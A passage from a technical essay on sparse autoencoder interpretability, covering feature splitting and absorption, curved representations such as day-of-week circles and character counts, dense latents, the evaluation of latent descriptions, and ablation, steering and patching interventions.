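One of the novel latents responded to the phrase "make sure". The closest latents in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3 with it. When this latent was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 on other inputs. The larger dictionary's error rose about half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller dictionary's coarser latents therefore didn't capture something specific about "make sure".

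Many other latents in the larger dictionaries were not novel. Some were narrower versions of a latent in a smaller dictionary, as expected from splitting. Others resembled several latents in a smaller dictionary, as a latent for blue squares would resemble one for blue and one for square. 94 per cent of latents had a close match in another dictionary of the same size, so the differences between larger and smaller dictionaries came mainly from size.

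Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a "meta-SAE" to rebuild the writing directions of the 49,152 latents in one GPT-2 dictionary from a second dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents. It used about four meta-latents per direction. For example, the latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into those for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

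These breakdowns are informative but far from exact. The meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance in the writing directions. A language model given only descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked the right latent out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

It is less clear what we can conclude about the network from these breakdowns. The capital E in "Einstein" looks like absorption, where the latent for a word also writes the direction for its first letter. The link with other scientists could have a different cause. Toy networks with too few dimensions place variables that occur together in similar directions, so a network could have a separate variable for Einstein whose direction is close to those of other scientists. A meta-SAE would break that direction into parts as well. Meta-SAEs also favor sparsity in the same way as ordinary SAEs, so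 we have no more reason to treat meta-latents as the network's units than ordinary latents.

The experiments are evidence that making the dictionary larger is not enough. Larger dictionaries add information that small ones lack, but they also add combinations. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, though they studied only two language models and no dictionaries with millions of latents.

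### Can several levels of detail be right?

A dictionary that divides things differently from the network may still be usable, since descriptions at several levels of detail can all be accurate. In the example of coloured shapes, suppose a later neuron responds to anything blue. A researcher with the pair dictionary would find that the latents for blue squares and blue circles affect the neuron equally and the latents for red shapes don't affect it, and could add the two blue latents' effects to get the effect of blue.

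This works for a clean split if the researcher knows which latents belong together. The pattern is obvious with two shapes, but with 100 shapes it would be spread over 100 latents. Absorption is harder to correct because a researcher who measured the effect of "starts with S" through latent 6510 would miss "short" and any other S word on which the latent fails to fire, and couldn't detect the omission from that latent's activity alone.

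A single dictionary can also include several levels. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train one large dictionary that contains smaller ones, like Russian nesting dolls. Its latents have a fixed order. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the main part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

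In their largest experiment, the sizes in $\mathcal{M}$ were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents therefore had to reconstruct each activation as well as they could on their own. If an early latent for words starting with S were inactive on "short", and only a late latent compensated, all the smaller reconstructions would be worse, so training now penalizes absorption.

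In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found a latent in an ordinary dictionary for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a larger ordinary dictionary, the corresponding latent was not active on "Lily", because that name had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary also had latents for individual names, but its general latent for female words was still active on "Lily".

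On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and splitting than BatchTopK SAEs with the same average number of active latents (L0). The table gives the results for an L0 of 40.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter, on average | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The nested dictionaries also isolated concepts better. For instance, removing the latents for one profession impaired detection of other professions less. With more latents active, the nested dictionaries preserved the model's next-token predictions about as well as ordinary SAEs did, despite slightly worse reconstructions. They took about 50 per cent longer to train.

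This is good evidence that much of the absorption comes from the training objective and is avoidable, but it doesn't show that the new latents are the network's variables. The early latents are general because general patterns help to reconstruct many activations, whether or not later layers use them. The result also depends on the dictionary sizes the researchers choose. With three colours and three shapes, an inner dictionary of six latents would favour a latent for each colour and each shape, while one of nine would have room for every pair.

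In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) report that nested dictionaries still contain redundant, composite and unstable latents. Their method takes some account of what the rest of the network does by scoring each latent after training. The score is the latent's value multiplied by how steeply the next-token loss changes along its writing direction. They keep the smallest group of latents that accounts for 90 per cent of the total score, fix that group's reading directions and retrain everything else.

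After seven rounds on Gemma-2-2B, 197 latents had been selected in both of the last two rounds. That is a small share of the dictionary's roughly 65,000 latents, but the selection considered only the core and the innermost group of the dictionary. The last round also didn't discover these latents independently, because it started with their reading directions already in place. The result shows that these latents remained useful after retraining, but not that the network has 197 basic variables.

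### One curve and two sets of directions

So far, the network's own units have been directions, even where the dictionary combined them wrongly. But the activations that represent a quantity with a natural order, such as the day of the week, may trace a curve, as they do for token positions in GPT-2 small.

An SAE might divide a curve that winds through ten dimensions among 500 latents, with only a few active at any point. The network itself might divide the same curve among 100 directions, which later layers use in their calculations. If the curve has 1,000 steps, the SAE's latents might cover two steps each. The network might use 20 of its directions for the last 20 steps, where small differences matter, and spread the other 80 over the remaining 980 steps, at about 12 steps each.

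The SAE would then divide most of the curve too finely and its end too coarsely. Its latents would still have precise labels and reconstruct the activations well. Adding more latents would improve the reconstruction but wouldn't show where the network itself divides the curve, because that depends on later layers. The network may also use the curve as a whole, without dividing it.

### Days on a circle

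Circles show how a network could calculate with a shape. Number the days from Monday as 0 to Sunday as 6, and place day $d$ at the point

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi d}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi d}{7}\right)$$

Moving forward by $n$ days means rotating the circle by $n$ sevenths of a full turn. Rotating by three sevenths takes Saturday to Tuesday, and the same rotation gives the right answer for every other starting day. One axis wouldn't be enough to tell all the days apart, since Tuesday and Sunday, for instance, have the same value along the first axis.

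*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) uses SAEs to search for such shapes. It reports circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to add days or months, as in the sum about Saturday. This is a stronger claim than finding a circle in the activations, because the calendar is circular and could produce that pattern even if the model didn't use it.

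*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes that the representations of the days of the week form a ring. It runs Llama-3.1-8B on sentences that express uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and compares the resulting activations with a ring fitted to the seven days.

Uncertainty about the day is useful here because seven fixed points can't distinguish a ring from seven separate directions whose endpoints happen to lie on one. If the day is a position on a ring, a state halfway between Monday and Wednesday should lie on the ring, near Tuesday. If each day has its own direction from the centre, an equal mixture of Monday and Wednesday should lie on the straight line between them, at about 62 per cent of the ring's radius. In that case, one latent per day might be a reasonable unit after all.

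### Counting characters to the end of a line

Claude 3.5 Haiku, another of Anthropic's models, provides more detailed evidence for a curve. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how it predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. In one example, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. If the next word is "tin", it fits, because the word and the space before it bring the line to 46 characters. "Aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. The model receives tokens, not visible characters, so it has to track how many characters are in the line.

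Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages followed a twisting curve. Capturing 95 per cent of their variance took six dimensions. The model therefore does not seem to store the count along a single direction, even though a linear probe predicted the current count from the activations with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 is perfect.

The researchers also trained a variant of the SAE on several layers, which gave them a sparse dictionary of 10 million latents. Ten of these tracked the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, with wider ranges at higher counts. Usually two were active at a time. Together the ten latents reconstructed the curve closely, with slight kinks near their own directions, much as a few straight pieces can approximate a bend.

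Gurnee and colleagues tested the curve by intervention. Removing the space it occupies from an early layer made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. In a more precise test, they changed the count that the model had for the "aluminum" example. If $\mu_c$ is the average activation at count $c$, they replaced the activation $a$ with

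$$a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

They did this at three early layers for the last two tokens, trying many values of $c$. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve changed whether the model broke the line.

They also traced how later parts of the model use the curve. The model has another curve for the line width, and some attention heads rotate one curve to line up with the other at a particular offset. These heads respond strongly when the number of characters remaining in the line falls in a certain range. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of that number. The model then places this estimate and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular spaces, where a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

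We can also describe this process as groups of latents that excite and inhibit one another. Gurnee and colleagues consider both descriptions valid, but they argue that using latents imposes a "complexity tax" by breaking a simple operation into many small interactions. A single rotation explains all the counts at once, whereas explaining them with latents requires a connection for each pair of ranges.

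Their study also shows why sparse dictionaries are useful. The team made little progress on understanding the task without one at first, partly because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They learned what to look for from the latents. Finding the curve was then fairly easy because they could sort the activations by a known number. They expect this approach to be much harder for a concept with no obvious scale.

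*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) later studied the same task and found a weaker role for a simplified version of the shape, a helix fitted to the counts at layer 5. Removing the helix had little effect for shorter lines, but the errors grew as the lines became wider. The helix fitted the base model poorly over counts from 20 to 300, with an $R^2$ of 0.18.

They also trained the model to arrange its counts along an ideal helix, which gave an average error of 7.3 characters. Using a straight line instead gave 8.4, and training directly on line breaks gave 4.6. A curve therefore seems to help a little more than a line, but an ideal helix doesn't fully describe what the model uses.

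### Why the arrangement matters

A list of labeled latents doesn't include how their directions are arranged relative to one another. If Tuesday and Friday swapped places on the circle of days, an SAE could still have one latent for each day, with the same labels, L0 and reconstruction error. But rotating Monday by a seventh of a turn would now give Friday instead of Tuesday, so a network that adds days by rotation would get the answer wrong.

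The missing information is available in principle, since one can calculate the angle between any two writing directions, but the angle is harder to interpret. Two latents may have similar directions because they cover neighbouring stretches of a curve, because one has absorbed part of the other, or because the layer had too few dimensions to separate them. Only the first reason suggests that later layers might compute with the position between them.

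Geometry can also matter when no single latent looks important. Gurnee and colleagues argue that storing a count along a curve is a compromise between two bad alternatives. Giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would take up 150 dimensions, while putting them all on one line would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart. A curve that ripples through six dimensions keeps them distinguishable using far fewer dimensions. An explanation of any one direction along the curve would leave out how the counts are arranged.

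### Useful directions that are not sparse

The search for sparse latents also assumes that the network's variables are rarely active. Some variables, such as the current position in a sentence, should be relevant almost everywhere. Trained SAEs contain latents that are active on a large share of tokens, and researchers have often regarded them as mistakes to remove.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents, which they defined as those active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, come from SAE training. At layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, they removed the space spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had very few dense latents. When they instead removed the space spanned by an equal number of sparser latents, dense latents appeared as before.

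The most active latents usually came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's value can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent one quantity that can be positive or negative. In such cases, the natural unit is the line the pair shares rather than either latent alone.

Sun and colleagues also looked for what the dense directions do, because the retraining experiment doesn't show that the network uses them. Some latents tracked position in a sentence, paragraph or the whole text. Others distinguished nouns, verbs and other content words from words such as "the" and "in". In the last layers, some raised or lowered the scores of all tokens that begin with a certain letter.

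Their clearest causal evidence concerns how confident the model is. The model's last step multiplies the activation by a matrix to get a score for each token, and this matrix maps some directions to almost zero. Before that step, a normalisation divides the activation by a measure of its length. Adding to a direction that the matrix maps to almost zero makes the activation longer, so the division shrinks everything else more. For example, dividing (3, 0) by its length, 3, gives (1, 0). If the second entry rises to 4, the length becomes 5 and the first entry becomes 0.6 after dividing. As the other entries shrink, the scores move closer together and the model's prediction becomes less confident.

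Sun and colleagues found a pair of dense latents that behaves in this way. Its activity was strongly correlated with the model's uncertainty, and removing its direction made the model's predictions more certain. The effect was much smaller when they kept the normalisation fixed, as this explanation implies. Such a latent has a real function, but reading the texts on which it is active is unlikely to reveal that function.

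Another group of dense latents seemed to change meaning between texts. One pair of these latents separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering along such pairs often moved the model's continuation towards the matching topic in the current text. For the 11 pairs that steered best, a language model judge could not match between 2 and 5 per cent of continuations to examples from the same text. When the examples came from other texts, it could not match between 53 and 80 per cent.

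These directions may work like temporary labels for the current topic. If so, they have a role in the computation but no fixed meaning. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that each direction instead has one general meaning that is hard for people to describe.

They could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse variables. Even where the network uses a dense space, the SAE may have learned the wrong directions within it, because many dense latents are active at the same time and different combinations of them can rebuild the activations equally well.

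## What does knowing when a direction is active establish?

Most published labels for a dictionary's latents describe when the latent is active, in a phrase such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge". It therefore matters how accurate these descriptions are and what we can conclude from them if they are right.

### From examples to a description

To label a latent, researchers run a large collection of text through the network, pick out the passages where the latent's value is highest, and have a person or a language model describe what those passages share. Some versions of this method also include passages where the value is low, to make it easier to see what distinguishes the high-value passages.

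The next step is to score the description. One method treats it as a yes-or-no rule. A second language model receives the description and some new passages, and has to pick out the passages in which the latent is active. In another method, the second model predicts how strongly the latent is active on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

In 2023, Bills and others used predicted values to score GPT-4's descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They calculated each score from ten passages, five where the neuron's values were highest and five chosen at random.

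Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked these descriptions with two separate measures. Let $D$ be the test inputs that fit the description and $A$ the test inputs on which the neuron is active. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap D|}{|D|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap D|}{|A|}$$

A description that is too broad has low precision, because the neuron is inactive on many inputs that fit it. Recall is low when the description is too narrow, because the neuron is also active on inputs that don't fit. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high.

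### Why the strongest examples hide a broad description

Suppose a latent is active on 1 token in 10,000, its description fits 1 token in 1,000, and every token it is active on fits the description. In a million tokens, the latent is active on 100 and the description fits 1,000, so the latent is active on only 10 per cent of the tokens that fit. As a predictor of when the latent is active, the description has a recall of 1, but a precision of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18. Most of the usual checks would miss that the description is too broad.

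| Check | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Read the 20 strongest examples | All 20 fit the description |
| Tell 50 active tokens from 50 random inactive ones | 99.95% correct |
| Predict "active" or "inactive" for all million tokens | 99.91% correct |
| Take 50 tokens that fit the description | The latent is active on about 5 |

The strongest examples can't show that the description is too broad, since they are all active tokens and the description fits every active token. Random inactive tokens seldom help either, because only 900 of the 999,900 fit the description. Accuracy over all tokens is even less informative, because the description "never active" would be right 99.99 per cent of the time, more often than the real description.

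Feature splitting and absorption make such cases likely. When a dictionary divides a category among several latents, one latent may activate on only a tenth of the category's examples, even though the examples that activate it most strongly all belong to the category.

Huang and colleagues use a similar example to show that a perfect score from ten passages can be misleading. Imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000", with the description "the years 2000 and 2001". The five strongest passages all contain "2000". The description's error shows up only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If a share $q$ of all passages does, the chance of this is

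$$1 - (1 - q)^5 \approx 5q$$

If $q$ is 0.1 per cent, the test would miss the error about 199 times in 200. Finding the error requires searching for inputs that fit the description and checking whether the neuron is active on them.

### One direction with several meanings

A description can also depend on which texts the researchers used. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that a single BERT neuron may seem to encode one simple concept when it actually encodes something far more complex. The same neuron could appear to have different meanings in different datasets.

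Linear combinations of neurons, which are directions not aligned with any one neuron, gave the same misleading impression as single neurons did.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space and partly to the datasets, each of which contains only a narrow range of English sentences. If sentences with similar meanings have similar activations, the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be close together and therefore similar in meaning. The sentences found there also depend on the dataset.

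These directions were dense, with a nonzero value on every sentence, so the strongest examples left out nearly all of their activity. An SAE latent is zero on most tokens, so there is less activity to overlook. But the choice of dataset can still lead to a wrong interpretation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a latent that responds to mentions of both Socrates and Los Angeles. Someone who studied it on philosophy texts would conclude that it was a latent for Socrates.

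A common theme among the examples that activate a direction most strongly is weak evidence that the direction is special, because SAEs trained on networks with random weights can also get good description scores.

### How accurate were the neuron descriptions?

Roughly 1,700 neuron descriptions, the best 0.6 per cent of the collection, had scored at least 0.8 with Bills and others' method. Huang and colleagues tested 300 of them. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put each into a sentence. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted the description. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and left out ambiguous ones.

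On average, precision was 0.64, recall was 0.50 and F1 was 0.56. Pairing the descriptions with random neurons gave an F1 of zero, so the descriptions contained some information about their neurons. But within this top group, descriptions with higher GPT-4 scores weren't more accurate. The correlation between that score and F1 was −0.1. One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

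This test counts every value above zero as activity. That makes it severe for neurons, because their weaker values are often harder to interpret than their strongest ones. The rule is more reasonable for SAE latents, which have a threshold.

The wording of the descriptions was also ambiguous. It is unclear whether "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks, and more than 30 per cent of the descriptions contained the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language than in English.

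Huang and colleagues then tested whether the descriptions could identify neurons that the network used. The network should complete "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If some neurons carry the year, giving them the values they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". The researchers replaced the values of increasingly large groups of neurons in this way, choosing the neurons by the GPT-4 score of a relevant description, at random, or by how closely their activity matched the relevant words.

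On most tasks, the neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as random ones. Those chosen for numbers had more effect, but still much less than neurons chosen by matching activity. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons whose activity matched best accounted for 80 per cent of the effect. Accurate information about when neurons are active can therefore help find the ones that matter, at least as a group. No single neuron the researchers tested could change the answer.

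### Descriptions that face a test

One improvement is to test a description on new texts before accepting it. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) have a language model propose four explanations of a latent from the ten passages that activate it most strongly. The system then writes a short text to test each explanation, runs the text through the network and measures the latent's value. Depending on the result, it accepts, rejects or revises the explanation, or tries a different test. Finally, it combines the accepted explanations into one description.

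The public database Neuronpedia described a latent in Qwen3-4B as "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found no activity, and narrowed the description to the ending of "can't". For a latent in Gemma-2-2B that responds to locks in program code, SAGE tested sentences such as "He turned the lock on the door" and ruled out ordinary uses of the word.

Han and colleagues scored the final descriptions in two ways. To measure generative accuracy, they had a language model write sentences from the description alone, then calculated the share of sentences in which the latent reached at least half of its highest value in the ten original passages. They measured predictive accuracy as the average correlation between the latent's predicted and actual values on unseen passages with high, medium and low activity.

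The comparison covered four layers in each of three models, and GPT-5 wrote the descriptions for both methods. Averaged over the twelve layers, generative accuracy was 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for the Neuronpedia method. The difference in predictive accuracy was smaller, at 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia. There were ten latents per layer, so these averages are based on 120 latents.

Generative accuracy improved more because only that score penalises broad descriptions. In the example with 1 token in 10,000, sentences containing a random sample of tokens that fit the description would activate the latent only about a tenth of the time. But a language model won't sample at random. If asked for days of the week, it may write "Monday" much more often than "Thursday", and it may never include an unusual case.

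Generative accuracy also does not show when a description is too narrow. "Mentions of Socrates" could score perfectly for the latent that also responds to Los Angeles. SAGE reduces this risk by keeping several explanations at once, but they all start from the same ten passages. If none of those mentions Los Angeles, SAGE may never test whether the latent responds to it.

### Training a model to describe latents

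Testing one latent at a time is slow, and the results don't improve the describing model. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train that model, first to reproduce Neuronpedia's descriptions and then on the test results. They add the latent's writing direction to the model's own activations at a placeholder token in its instructions.

The model then writes several descriptions for each latent in a new set. Another language model writes sample texts from each description, and the researchers record the latent's highest value across those texts. They train the describing model to prefer descriptions with high values over plausible ones with lower values, then repeat the process with the improved model.

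The table gives generative accuracy at two layers of each network, as a percentage. The descriptions labelled GPT-5 and Claude also come from Neuronpedia.

| Source of the descriptions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia default | 21 and 28 | 34 and 28 | 38 and 16 |
| GPT-5 | 39 and 49 | 54 and 47 | 35 and 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 and 49 | 56 and 50 | 44 and 19 |
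| SAEExplainer | 46 and 55 | 58 and 52 | 54 and 27 |

SAEExplainer did best at all six layers, although its lead over the strongest alternative was under three points at both layers of Llama. Even its descriptions often failed. At the second layer of Gemma-2-27B, nearly three quarters of the sentences did not activate the latent strongly enough to count.

The training reward may be part of the reason, because it uses only the highest value over all the sample texts. Suppose each text produced from a broad description has a one in ten chance of activating the latent. With ten texts, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will activate it, and the description then gets the same reward as a precise description with the same highest value.

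The SAEExplainer paper compares two descriptions of a latent in Gemma-2-9B. Neuronpedia described it as responding to code and web development, but a text written from that description didn't activate it at all. SAEExplainer's description mentioned the Dart programming language, its core library, a particular Flutter file, the "Zone" class, and the terms "async" and "Future". A text containing all of these gave the latent a value of 135.54, well above the previous recorded maximum of 80.589. SAEExplainer's description is much better, but the test doesn't show which of the listed items are responsible for the activation.

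### Weak activity and busy latents

Even a fair yes-or-no test ignores how strongly a latent is active, and an unfair one can provide almost no evidence about whether a description of the latent is correct. If a latent is active on 1 token in 10,000 and the test uses 1,000 random tokens, there is a 90 per cent chance that the latent is active on none of them. In that case, any description that leads to the prediction "inactive" for every token gets a perfect score.

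Predicting strength on a scale from zero to the latent's maximum is sensitive to outliers. If one value is 100 and all the others are below 10, a ten-step scale puts all the others in the lowest step.

Zhang and Wang's alternative, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), sorts a latent's values into low, medium and high groups, with boundaries that depend on that latent's own distribution. For each question, a language model sees one passage from each group and must rank the three by the latent's value, using only the latent's description. The score is the share of questions where the model gets the order exactly right. Random guessing would score 1 in 6.

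They tested this on 80 artificial latents by comparing the correct description with one that swapped the contexts of high and medium activity. DAME gave the correct description the higher score for all 80. Predicting strength on a fixed scale did so for 67. Yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22, because the two descriptions are the same about when the latent is active.

DAME also takes account of how much of the dictionary's activity comes from each latent. A latent's dominance on an input $x$ is its share of the total:

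$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

Zhang and Wang ranked the latents in more than 600 SAEs by average dominance and sampled over 28,000 of them. The most dominant quarter had an average score of 61.8 per cent, compared with 64.1 per cent for the rest. This 2.3-point gap is small, and about a third of the SAEs didn't have it. It was larger in some architectures, reaching 5.9 points for BatchTopK, and absent on average in two others. The result is still a reason to check the most active latents separately, because wrong descriptions of a few of these latents can distort the account of many inputs. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active latents accounted for 7.8 per cent of the activity on each input.

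Zhang and Wang describe the dominant latents as those that contribute most to the model's computation. Dominance doesn't measure this contribution, because it is calculated entirely from the SAE's own values. Zhang and Wang acknowledge elsewhere that their criteria are not sufficient for causal use, which also depends on what later layers do with a latent.

DAME fixes the problems with rare latents and with strength, but it is unlikely to expose the broad description in the 1-in-10,000-token example. Tokens that fit this description but don't activate the latent make up less than 0.1 per cent of all inactive tokens, so hardly any question would include one. A thorough evaluation would need both DAME's ordering test for strength and a separate search for inactive tokens that fit the description.

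### When a description is enough

Some uses of SAEs do not need a description that matches the latent exactly. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes acting on a concept the researcher already has in mind from finding one the researcher could not have specified beforehand.

SAEs have done poorly at detecting known concepts. Kantamneni and others assembled 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than those trained directly on the activations. According to Peng and colleagues, this is because an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation.

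When researchers use an SAE to discover patterns in data, the concepts its latents represent are the result. For example, Movva and others wanted to know what makes people click on a news headline. They trained an SAE on vectors representing whole texts, selected the latents that best predicted the number of clicks, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks". This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives they tried, and human raters found them more helpful.

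At this point the researchers no longer need the latent's values. They can label every headline for whether it mentions a protest and count the clicks. The count will be correct even if the latent was active on only a tenth of the headlines about protests. If the extra clicks came entirely from that tenth, the researchers will find that the effect for protests in general is weaker or absent.

This is a strong case for using SAEs to generate hypotheses about texts. Researchers can also audit language models by applying the same method to the models' answers. In one study that Peng and colleagues cite, latents helped researchers find that people's recorded preferences often favoured toxic answers.

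The argument is harder to apply to a model's internal computation, although Peng and colleagues include that among their successes. When a model writes a rhyming couplet, a latent for "rabbit" may be active before the second line begins, which suggests that the model is planning to end the line with that word. Labelling texts for rabbits can't show whether it is, so the researchers who found this latent had to intervene on the model to confirm the plan.

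Peng and colleagues also acknowledge the view that the most important problems involve known concepts. For example, someone monitoring a model for deception knows the concept in advance and needs a detector that rarely misses it. An unreliable latent would be a serious problem in that case, even if it were useful for generating hypotheses.

### Different occasions, similar effects

Two latents can have different, accurate descriptions and still affect the network in much the same way. Zhang and Wang found an example in an SAE for the small language model Pythia-160M. Latent 41902 is active on "the", and latent 46571 is active on possessive forms such as "whose" and the ending "'s". In their sample, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times.

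Anyone reading the passages would count these as two separate concepts. The cosine similarity is only 0.21 between their reading directions but 0.74 between their writing directions. Zhang and Wang added equal amounts of each writing direction to 18 prompts on which neither latent was active, and measured the score of the same next token, "aim", each time. One direction raised the score by 0.56 on average and the other by 0.61. The two sets of effects were very similar across the prompts.

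They call this pattern feature sharding. A dictionary might likewise have several latents that all write "colour", each active in a different kind of sentence. This is only one worked example. Its descriptions correctly state when each latent is active, which depends on the reading direction and the threshold, but they leave out the effect of the writing direction.

More careful descriptions of the same kind would not fill this gap. A latent's value on a text depends only on the network up to the layer the SAE reads. If we replaced the weights above that layer with random numbers, the latent would still be active on the same tokens, so its precision, recall, generative accuracy and ranking score would not change, even though the later layers could no longer make sensible use of it. Some newer methods therefore also describe a latent by its effects on the output, but measuring those effects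 requires an intervention.

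## What does changing a direction establish?

Researchers measure a direction's effect by changing how much of it an activation contains, letting the model finish its run, and comparing the output with that of a normal run.

### Ablation, steering and patching

Let $x$ be an activation, $f_i(x)$ the value of latent $i$ and $d_i$ its writing direction. There are three common interventions:

- Ablation removes the latent's contribution, leaving $x - f_i(x)\,d_i$. It can have an effect only on inputs where the latent is active.
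- Steering adds some of the direction, giving $x + \alpha d_i$. The researcher chooses the amount $\alpha$, and the latent need not be active on the input.
- Patching gives part of the activation the value it has on a different input.

Patching takes two runs. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher stores one component's activation from the Eiffel Tower run and inserts it at the same place in the Colosseum run. If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably helps to determine the city. One can also patch along a single direction $v$ of length 1. If $x_A$ is the stored activation and $x_B$ the one to change, the result is

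$$x_B^{\text{patched}} = x_B + (v\cdot x_A - v\cdot x_B)\,v$$

The patched activation contains as much of $v$ as $x_A$ does and otherwise equals $x_B$.

Changing a direction and observing an effect gives stronger evidence than a correlation does. Suppose a latent is active whenever the model continues a text in French. The French prompt could cause both the activation and the French output, so the two would be correlated even if no later layer used the latent. But if a researcher adds the latent's direction during an English prompt and the model switches to French, the prompt can't explain the switch, because the runs with and without the added vector are otherwise identical.

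A change in the output shows that the direction has influence, at least for that prompt and that amount of change, but not that the network uses the latent's value as a variable. Removing the guitar latent changed the charge on a parcel, and zeroing a neuron in the layer that computes $x^2$ changed the result, although no later component used either value separately.

An intervention that has no effect can also mislead, because the network may represent the same variable elsewhere or other components may compensate. The preprint of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work on large language models in which later components, normally inactive, took over when researchers ablated an earlier one.

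### The effect depends on how later layers read

Suppose a layer writes one value along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8). If the first value is 2 and the second is 5, the activation is

$$2\,(1,\,0) + 5\,(0.6,\,0.8) = (5,\,4)$$

A later neuron with the weights (1, −0.75) recovers the first value exactly, since 5 − 0.75 × 4 = 2. The second value doesn't affect the result, because its writing direction, (0.6, 0.8), is at right angles to (1, −0.75). A neuron whose weights are the first writing direction, (1, 0), instead gets 5, which is the first value plus 0.6 times the second.

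| Change to the activation | Result | Neuron with weights (1, −0.75) | Neuron with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 4) | 2 | 5 |
| Add (1, 0) | (6, 4) | 3 | 6 |
| Add (0.6, 0.8) | (5.6, 4.8) | 2 | 5.6 |
| Add (0.8, −0.6) | (5.8, 3.4) | 3.25 | 5.8 |
| Subtract 2 × (1, 0) | (3, 4) | 0 | 3 |
| Remove everything along (1, 0) | (0, 4) | −3 | 0 |

Steering along (0.6, 0.8) changes one neuron's input but not the other's, so the effect of a direction depends on the weights that multiply the activation.

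The direction with the largest effect may also not be one the network writes along. Among vectors of length 1, (0.8, −0.6) raises the first neuron's input the most because it points along that neuron's weights, but the network writes no variable in that direction. A search for the most influential direction would therefore return a reading direction, and steering along it would also lower the second value by 0.75.

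The last two rows show two ways to ablate the first value. Subtracting its actual contribution brings the first neuron's input to 0, as it should. Removing everything along (1, 0) brings the input to −3, because three of the five units along that axis come from the second value. Removing everything along a direction can therefore make a variable seem more important than it is.

### A patch can activate an unused direction

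Patching along a direction can change the output even when the network doesn't use that direction in normal runs. For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but it does not affect the output. The second affects the output but is zero on all the data. Patching along the direction (1, 1) from an input with the concept into one without it changes the activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), which can change the output because the second coordinate is no longer zero.

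We now patch (1, 0) towards (−1, 0) along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$. Their dot products with $v$ are 0.71 and −0.71, so the patch adds −1.41 times $v$, which is (−1, −1). The result is (0, −1). The second coordinate is no longer zero, and the output changes.

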